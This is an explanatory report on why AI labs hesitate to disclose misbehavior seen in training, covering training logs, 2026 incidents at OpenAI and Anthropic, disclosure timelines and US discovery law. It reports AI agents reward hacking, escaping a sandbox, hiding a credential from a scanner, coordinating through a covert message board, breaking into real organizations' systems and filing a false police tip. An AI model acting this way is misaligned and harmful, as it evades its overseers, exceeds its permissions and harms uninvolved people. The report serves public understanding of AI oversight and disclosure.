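# Why AI labs hesitate to disclose misbehavior seen in training: lawsuits, regulators, reputation and reporting laws

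## What do labs see in training, and what would disclosing it involve?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They train and test each model for months before release and record what it does. Some of these records show misbehavior, such as cheating on a task, misstating what the model has done, or trying to access files and networks outside its permissions. The public learns of these episodes mostly from documents the labs write themselves, and the underlying records nearly always stay inside the company.

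If a lab releases records of misbehavior seen in training, they can turn up in a lawsuit, prompt an official inquiry or draw weeks of hostile press coverage. But California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require developers to report certain serious events to the authorities. How a lab weighs these pressures depends largely on what the records contain and what releasing them would involve.

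### What a training log contains

Much of the misbehavior appears during reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behavior that earns a higher score. In a coding task, for example, the model tries to repair a broken program, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the algorithm makes whatever the model did in them more likely next time.

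An attempt can pass in this loop without being honest. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi described an ordinary case from training its own model. Agents given a software repository to repair obtained the fix that human programmers had already published and built their answer from it. The tests passed, and an algorithm that rewards only passing tests will make the agents more likely to search for existing answers.

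A training log is the stored record of such attempts. Formats differ, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives a fair idea of the fields: identifiers that tie an attempt to a particular run and step, the full text the model produced, a digest of what its tools returned, the total reward and its components, and the version of the scoring code. If the model reasons in writing before or while it acts, the log can also hold that reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. A successful cheat raises the reward just as honest success would, so someone has to read the text, rather than rely on the score, to see what the model did.

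The same guide suggests that developers log only a sample of training attempts when the volume gets too high, so a complete log of a given run may not exist. The records that do exist are still enormous. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, some of them from RL, for cases where models had reached the internet without permission. A crude filter picked out 9.2 million, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review them, according to its alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents (2026).

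### Two cases from training

In February 2026, partway through reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes had spread to tasks that did not. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model from before it learned the habit, and changed the tasks responsible.

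The company reported this six months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also said that in April it had frozen all changes to its training environments (the tasks, tools and graders a model practices with) for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

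The public has only written descriptions of all this, not logs. Readers cannot tell how often the notes to the reviewer appeared, or whether the flagged tenth of the environments mostly involved cheating or mostly had broken tasks, which would be very different findings.

OpenAI released more about a subtler problem. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the finished version of its reasoning model o3 would occasionally write that the situation looked like an alignment test. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for the same remarks in saved versions of the model from a stage of RL aimed purely at capability, before any safety training. They reported on the company's alignment research blog, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), that the share of responses containing such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over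 that stage, although the stage included no alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero. A broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards and oversight, which they call metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. Metagaming does no harm by itself, as they point out, but a model would need it to behave well only when it expects to be checked.

The evidence that OpenAI published consists of charts, short excerpts of the model's reasoning with words cut out, and links to a few transcripts. The excerpts come from tests that the researchers ran on a late training version of the model, not from the training log. OpenAI stated that the observed rate of reward hacking in the training attempts themselves remained very low, but gave no figure. The researchers also found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" had gradually come to refer to oversight from outside the scenario,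 but spotting this required extensive manual reading and could not have been done from the excerpts.

### Degrees of disclosure

The least a lab can do is put a sentence or a rate in the system card, the report it publishes with a model on capabilities, tests and risks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, with success in about 0.01%. Even one attempt in two thousand episodes adds up to many attempts when a run contains a vast number of episodes. These numbers are useful, but an outsider can do little with them except compare them with the lab's other statements. If the search tool missed half the attempts, nobody outside Anthropic would know. This is a real concern because Anthropic's first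 scan for internet incidents, which covered about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, overlooked a set of files that turned out to contain a further break-in.

Selected excerpts show that a behavior occurred at least once, and they let readers dispute the lab's interpretation of it. They cannot show how common the behavior is, because the lab chose them.Neither can selected anecdotes, such as those from internal use in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of labs, observes that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

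A complete transcript removes doubt about what the lab cut from an episode. Anthropic released one in 2026, from an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems. In July the company had described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and it regretted making such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about itself. This is a good argument for releasing more transcripts, since readers of the July summary could not have caught the mistake.

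An even fuller release would include the logs, the environment and access to the model, so that an outsider could rerun an episode, alter it and count the results. Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments like this, whose results could not have been obtained by reading the logs alone. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In the original episode, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

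The closest thing to a full public release of training records comes from small-scale research. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict reward hacking before training starts, includes a plan to publish step-by-step records of RL runs on coding problems with known loopholes, such as a flaw that lets the model overwrite the tests that grade it. One suite covers 31 experimental settings and another covers 20 runs. Other researchers could use this data to test a detection method, but not to learn what happened in any frontier lab's own runs.

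### Who receives the records

A lab need not choose between the public and nobody. It can show records to vetted researchers under agreed terms, or to a regulator.

The best-documented case of vetted access followed an evaluation in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to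 thirty "for IP [intellectual property] reasons". The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents from training.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its staff were aware the report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stood by its conclusions. Such investigations are also expensive. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. If a lab released its full logs publicly, most outside researchers would not be able to afford to analyze all of them.

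METR has since asked for broader access. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, interviewing staff, and searching the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred there. For that search, an outsider would need access to the training records.

A lab can disclose more to a regulator than to the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted reports and give the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulatory bodies. The public then has to trust those who see the full reports, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have the technical expertise and agility for the job.

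### Reasons to withhold that have nothing to do with courts or reputation

A training log reveals the tasks, the components of the reward and the tools, which are much of what a competitor would need to copy a training run. OpenAI's redactions in the METR report even covered half of a name that one agent had given itself. Companies in other industries guard safety data in the same way. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) with people who work on self-driving cars. The interviewees regarded crash data as a competitive asset and feared that their ways of collecting and annotating it would reveal how their systems worked.

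Rivals can also train their own models on released reasoning, a practice known as distillation. A successful attempt with the chain of thought written out is nearly ready to use as training data. A million transcripts might help a competitor a great deal, so distillation is a decent reason to refuse to release full logs. It is a poor reason to withhold excerpts, because thirty quotations would help very little.

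Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold some transcripts than others. Records of real use contain customers' conversations. OpenAI, for example, confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and it could hardly publish those exchanges without asking the users. An invented coding exercise contains no private information, so privacy is a weak objection for much of RL. The objection is stronger when an agent gets into real systems. In one of the 2026 evaluation incidents, a Claude model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, and publishing the unedited transcript could expose that data.

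Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold a transcript, because a record of a successful break-in can show readers how to repeat it. Anthropic once deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that were open to reward hacking, and in later tests that model gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. That transcript should not be published in full. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives a milder possible reason for withholding, which is that text about misbehaving models ends up in the training data of later models and may teach them to misbehave. Still, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, including the attack, so hazardous content does not always rule out publication.

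### Why outsiders can rarely identify the motive

Fear of lawsuits would produce much the same silence. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying for it. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. Privilege keeps certain communications, such as those made to obtain legal advice, out of discovery. A lab worried about liability might keep its logs private, trim its excerpts and word its descriptions of incidents carefully, but a lab with valuable training methods would do the same even if it had no such worry.

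The lab's own explanation will not settle why it withheld information. A lab can respectably cite intellectual property in a footnote, but it would be awkward to say that its lawyers advised against disclosure, and privilege would normally protect the lawyers' memo.

*On closed-door AI safety research* says with confidence that labs keep some safety research internal. It is much less confident about why, but suggests that lack of time and the effort of writing up probably explain most of it. The essay cites differing accounts from people who have worked at OpenAI. Leo Gao said the company publishes most of its research relevant to extreme risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. Their remarks concern research papers rather than raw logs.

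A lab's conduct can sometimes indicate why it withholds records. Trade secrets and distillation are reasons to keep records from competitors, so a lab with no other concern should be willing to show full logs to researchers who have promised confidentiality. OpenAI did something close to this with the July evaluation transcripts, and Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. These steps suggest that neither company's overriding fear is outsiders seeing its documents. But OpenAI's invitation left out the earlier incidents from training, and commercial secrecy, shortage of time or legal caution could each plausibly explain that omission.

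## What have labs disclosed so far, and what prompted them?

Most of the detailed disclosures of 2026 came out between July and October, after an accident at OpenAI that another company noticed first. The events they describe go back further, in one case to August 2025.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, OpenAI published its post about a model built to work alone for long periods. Most of the post covers limited internal use, but its clearest example comes from an internal evaluation based on a public contest in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems,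 and then posted to GitHub. In another case, it disguised an access credential so that a security scanner would miss it, and wrote openly that this was the purpose.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and let staff use it again "several weeks" before the post appeared. It didn't say when the misbehavior happened, so the delay was at least several weeks and could have been much longer. No victim, reporter or rival seems to have forced OpenAI to disclose it. Outsiders had already seen one result, the GitHub submission, but didn't know how it had reached them. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already copied the method. One of them was an Anthropic model that another company was testing, and it credited OpenAI's model in its entry.

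### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. On July 19, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and a day later its staff contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favorite detail because it was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

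OpenAI told the public on July 21, one day after it linked the intrusion to its agents and ten days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face published its own technical account, which Fortune (2026) covered on July 29. One of the employees who wrote it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The public could therefore compare two companies' accounts, which is impossible when the misbehavior never leaves a lab's training systems.

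One day is fast, but OpenAI had seen the underlying behavior much earlier, in training. OpenAI's August 26 technical report traces it to May 8, when an agent in a training run had a task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, but it left a file behind. On May 12, an agent in a different training run used the same server to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server was working as a message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

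More warnings followed during evaluations. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, made fixes and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents were back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

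In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, OpenAI publicly described the message boards in training for the first time. That was about ten weeks after the internal team had seen one.

Of the information in the August report that the public could not have learned from Hugging Face, the largest share is about training. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation attempts and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the breach. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. Probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized messaging between agents also rose in one of the runs. The evidence consists of charts and a few described examples, and the chart for probing covers only "some part of training"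 for a single run.

OpenAI did much of the analysis because of the breach, and it acknowledged that the investigation had uncovered ways of gaming tasks that it had not known about. Without the breach, it might still have published its findings, but it might have had fewer of them and less reason to publish.

### The questions OpenAI left out of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the same day. OpenAI had set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. METR listed seven agreed questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed.

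Although this was the question most likely to produce an answer OpenAI would find comfortable, it was a sensible one to ask. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the ones that usually looked for ways to cheat.

Under the agreement, the investigators would not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior had arisen in training. They also would not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained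 and used that model.

The narrow scope is defensible. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI was also generous within the limits it had set, inviting the investigators back twice after a planned two-day visit and giving them much more data. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and said that, apart from the redactions it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

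Still, the limits meant that outsiders checked the evaluation but only OpenAI explained the training. The two reports differ on the agents' motive, which both teams examined. OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If OpenAI's account of the training contains a similar mistake, nobody outside the company has had the records to find it.

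### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its old evaluation transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. On July 27 it notified the organizations it could reach, and on July 30 it published its account.

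The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model worked out in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

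Anthropic stressed that it had found the incidents through a "proactive review", whereas in OpenAI's case the victim spoke before the company did. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review, and it urged other labs to search their own records. In September it reported a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner.

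A different tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, disclosed an incident before Anthropic did. On August 4, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic disclosed the training problems last. In the August 31 post that described the notes to "the reviewer", it revealed that some training runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Labs try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several faulty settings and overhauled the system during its April freeze, but it did not say how many runs were affected or which models they produced.

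Anthropic wrote the post mainly in response to the summer's incidents, and it discussed the training history because it suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the break-ins. As with OpenAI, the public learned about training because something had gone wrong in an evaluation.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious cases, including tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access, and published the results on October 9. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reported that in these cases Claude had, among other things, submitted forms without authorization, exploited basic software flaws and gotten around restrictions on public data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organizations involved because some had asked it not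 to.

Others quickly named two. The Philadelphia police announced that morning that a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

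The State Department confirmed the other case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites a spokesman as saying the department did not process the applications because all were incomplete, and credits the New York Times with the earlier report. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan outlet PJ Media, quotes a department official as confirming 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. If the first date is right, more than a year passed before anyone noticed.

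### Where the time went

The delays look different if we separate the time a lab took to notice an event from the time it then took to tell the public.

| Case | Stage | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-running model | Internal use and evaluation | No dates given | At least several weeks before July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI |
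| OpenAI: agents' message board | Training | From May 12 | About May 26 (one team) | August 5 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Evaluation | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (breach), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organizations | Evaluation | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: notes to "the reviewer" | Training | February | February | August 31 | Anthropic |
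| Anthropic: false police tip | Evaluation | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | Philadelphia police |
| Anthropic: visa forms | Evaluation | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | About October 9 | The press |

In the evaluation cases, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incidents. It took 72 days to discover the police tip and another 11 to publish. It took roughly three months to find the earliest break-in and then six days to announce the break-ins. This suggests that Anthropic had not been reading its own transcripts, rather than that it was withholding incidents it knew about. Anthropic more or less conceded this when it wrote that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluations after the fact.

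In the two training cases, people inside the lab knew about the misbehavior before the public did, by about 71 days for OpenAI's message board and at least six months for Anthropic's notes to the reviewer. Neither episode is known to have harmed anyone outside the lab, so there was nobody to notify, and engineers may have treated them as faults to fix. Two cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI took only days to disclose a later incident, from a training run on September 20, though the labs were under far more scrutiny by then.

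All these figures depend on the lab's own account of when it "knew," even when officials are the ones repeating it. A company that wants to look prompt has a reason to count from when senior staff understood an event rather than from the first alert. OpenAI's one-day delay becomes more than three weeks if counted from the June 27 alert. METR and Redwood could not test the company's timeline because their terms excluded its investigation process.

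### What prompted each disclosure

The post on the long-running model is the clearest unprompted disclosure. Routine system cards and OpenAI's metagaming study were also unprompted. The August post about Anthropic's training is harder to classify, because nobody outside the company had found out about the February episode, but Anthropic might not have described it without the July incidents.

In other cases, an outsider disclosed the incident first. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and the UK institute reported what happened in its own test. Google confirmed a May incident in September, after a press report. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report, the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

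The Philadelphia police also announced the false murder tip hours before Anthropic did, but they knew about it because Anthropic had told them two days earlier, so the victim did not force the lab to speak. Telling the police may have made secrecy impractical, though, since a lab can hardly expect a police force to keep such news private.

Anthropic's July disclosure followed one by a rival. Its October disclosure did too, though less directly, since most of the cases it reported came from the review that started in July. Meta made its own disclosure on August 5, six days after Anthropic encouraged other labs to check their records, but the timing alone does not prove that Anthropic's encouragement led to it.

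Disclosure by one lab can prompt disclosure by another. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for similar problems, find some and publish them within ten days. It may also have made publishing less damaging for Anthropic, because Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder than OpenAI's, which it did at some length.

We can't tell from these disclosures how often labs keep quiet, because a case enters the record only when someone discloses it. Victims can't be relied on to report the other cases. Neither of the first two hacked organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and they might never have known if the company hadn't told them. When misbehavior is confined to training, there is no victim to notice it.

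A longer list of disclosures doesn't mean that a lab's models behave worse, since a lab that never searched for misbehavior would have a shorter list. Anthropic accounts for four of the seven rows in the table partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published minor cases.

### What stays inside

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* has the same difficulty, and the people from OpenAI whom it cites give conflicting accounts. Its comparison with self-driving cars makes it more plausible that labs hold research back, but isn't evidence about AI labs. Insiders are the right people to ask, but each sees only part of a company, and those who left on bad terms may best remember the times research was held back.

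Events in 2026 support a modest version of the claim that labs hesitate to disclose misbehavior seen in training. Anthropic knew for months about training problems that would have interested other researchers, including accidental training on chains of thought. In an April risk report, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It planned to ask some outside reviewers to read the removed text and judge whether the redactions were appropriate, which is a better check than most companies offer.

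There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that labs permanently bury findings because they look bad. Every delayed finding in the table was eventually published, but the table could not include a finding that a lab had successfully buried.

Labs disclose this kind of information most regularly in system cards, which they publish whether or not there has been a scandal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 treated reward hacking as a specific risk to test for and included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. Disclosures have become more specific over time, at least at Anthropic, whose more recent card for Mythos Preview gave rates from training itself.

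But the cards can only disclose problems the lab has noticed. Anthropic admitted in August that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat, and that it had not detected this until late in the model's training. By spring 2026 the company was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could check them.

Labs also normally publish cards when they release a model, so they have no launch deadline for describing how an unreleased model behaved in training, even if it is as capable as the ones they sell. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and one of the three Claude models in the July incidents was an internal test model.

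## How can a training log become evidence in a lawsuit?

In a US civil case, a lab may have to give the opposing side a training log it never published, because discovery covers relevant internal documents. Publication does affect whether anyone sues and what they know to ask for.

### One log, from server to courtroom

A company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 might sue OpenAI in federal court. To show that OpenAI had warning, the company could seek the log of the May training run in which an agent left a note asking others for a missing file.

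The first duty is to preserve evidence, and it begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, which may be long before either starts. If OpenAI had deleted the log in May during a routine clear-out, it would probably have broken no rule, because its agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. By July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it had good reason to expect a lawsuit or investigation and to tell staff to stop deleting relevant records.

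Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies only if the company should have kept the record, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm, such as barring the company from making a certain argument. The harshest penalties are telling the jury to presume that the lost record was damaging and deciding the whole case against the company. The judge can impose these only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

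Next, the plaintiff sends a written request, perhaps for all records of agents leaving messages for each other, and OpenAI normally has 30 days to respond. Rule 26 allows discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide whether a request is proportional, judges weigh how important the issues are, how much money is involved, which side has the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

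OpenAI could object that the log is irrelevant because it comes from training and the break-in happened during an evaluation, but this objection would be weak because OpenAI itself traced the break-in to the May training runs in its August report. If the plaintiff asked for every log of every run, OpenAI would have a stronger objection that producing them is too burdensome. METR's six-day investigation was already expensive, and a lawsuit could cover far more material. Judges often settle such disputes by ordering a company to produce only a sample or the results of a search.

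Trade secrets rarely justify withholding a relevant log altogether. A judge can issue a protective order under Rule 26(c) that limits access to, for example, outside lawyers and experts working on a locked-down computer. But that protection weakens when a lawyer attaches the log to an important court filing, because the public has a right to see court records and the company needs a good reason to keep them sealed.

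If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff must show that the log is genuine, and the judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, applies to statements by people, so it probably wouldn't exclude what a model wrote. The parties would be more likely to dispute what the model's reasoning proves. A passage in which a model plans to hide something would sound like a confession to many jurors. OpenAI could reply that a model's account of itself is unreliable and cite Anthropic, which regretted relying on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Engineers' messages about the log might do OpenAI more damage, because they could show what the company knew and when.

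### How far secrecy protects a lab

Before getting discovery, a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss by alleging enough facts to make the claim plausible. Someone who has never heard of the misbehavior can't do that. Staying silent therefore protects a lab, especially when the misbehavior was confined to training and so had no outside victim.

The protection is much weaker once a company is sued over something else. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a personal journal that came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to newspapers and authors who were suing over copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported that two months later the same judge ordered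 OpenAI to hand over testimony by Brockman and others from the Musk case. A training log disclosed in one lawsuit could likewise be handed over in another if it were relevant to both.

### The New York Times case and 20 million conversations

The copyright case is also the best guide to how a court might handle AI logs on a large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train AI models. The court has since combined that suit with others from publishers and authors. The disputed logs record users' conversations with ChatGPT, not models' attempts at tasks during training. The rulings therefore don't settle how a court would treat a training log, but the same discovery rules would apply.

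The publishers wanted the conversations as possible evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles. In January 2025, they complained that OpenAI was deleting some. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on May 13, required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user requested the deletion or privacy laws required it.

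OpenAI (2025) objected that this "sweeping, unprecedented order" threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Wang had already tried to calm such fears at a hearing by repeating that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He reasoned that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court ended the duty to save newly deleted conversations that autumn, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

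The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first asked for 120 million out of tens of billions. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026.

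Wang reasoned that conversations containing no copied articles were still relevant because OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defense that depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. A broad sample could show whether people used ChatGPT as a substitute for newspapers. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that Stein considered the users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected, because OpenAI had reduced the number of conversations and would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted use of the conversations. Stein also noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose phone calls are wiretapped.

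This reasoning could be awkward for a lab that defends itself by claiming its models rarely cheat in training. The lab might prefer to hand over only the transcripts its own monitor had flagged, but the plaintiff could answer that nobody can check how often the models cheat without seeing the unflagged transcripts too. Privacy would be a weak objection to handing over invented training tasks, just as it is to publishing them.

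In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In her *Opinion and Order* (2026), Wang also found that an employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not sufficiently prepared, and that this had impeded the plaintiffs' questioning, so she gave them more discovery.

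In a July motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and continued deleting after the preservation order. They also accused it of telling the court for two years that it couldn't search its data efficiently, when it had already run such searches itself. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20-million sample and to tell the jury that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying from their articles. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities, Moreno (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

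Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to persuade a judge that searching their training records is impossible, because each has described searching millions of its own records for misbehavior. They could still argue about the cost of a search.

The litigation has been expensive even without a verdict. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over evidence that they say OpenAI should have handed over at the start. The case has also made private remarks public. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* describes a filing that was unredacted on September 17. One newly public passage quoted OpenAI's head of ChatGPT calling the company's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November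 2 that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide all or part of a case without a trial.

### Why privilege rarely covers the log

Attorney-client privilege protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers but not the facts discussed in them, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If an engineer emails a training log to the company's lawyer and asks whether it creates a legal problem, the email is probably privileged, but the original log on the server is not.

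A related rule protects "work product", meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. The rule protects lawyers' opinions much more strongly.

A training log rarely qualifies under either rule, because software creates it automatically to help engineers train the model. The same goes for most bug reports and team messages, and copying a lawyer into the conversation doesn't make it a request for legal advice.

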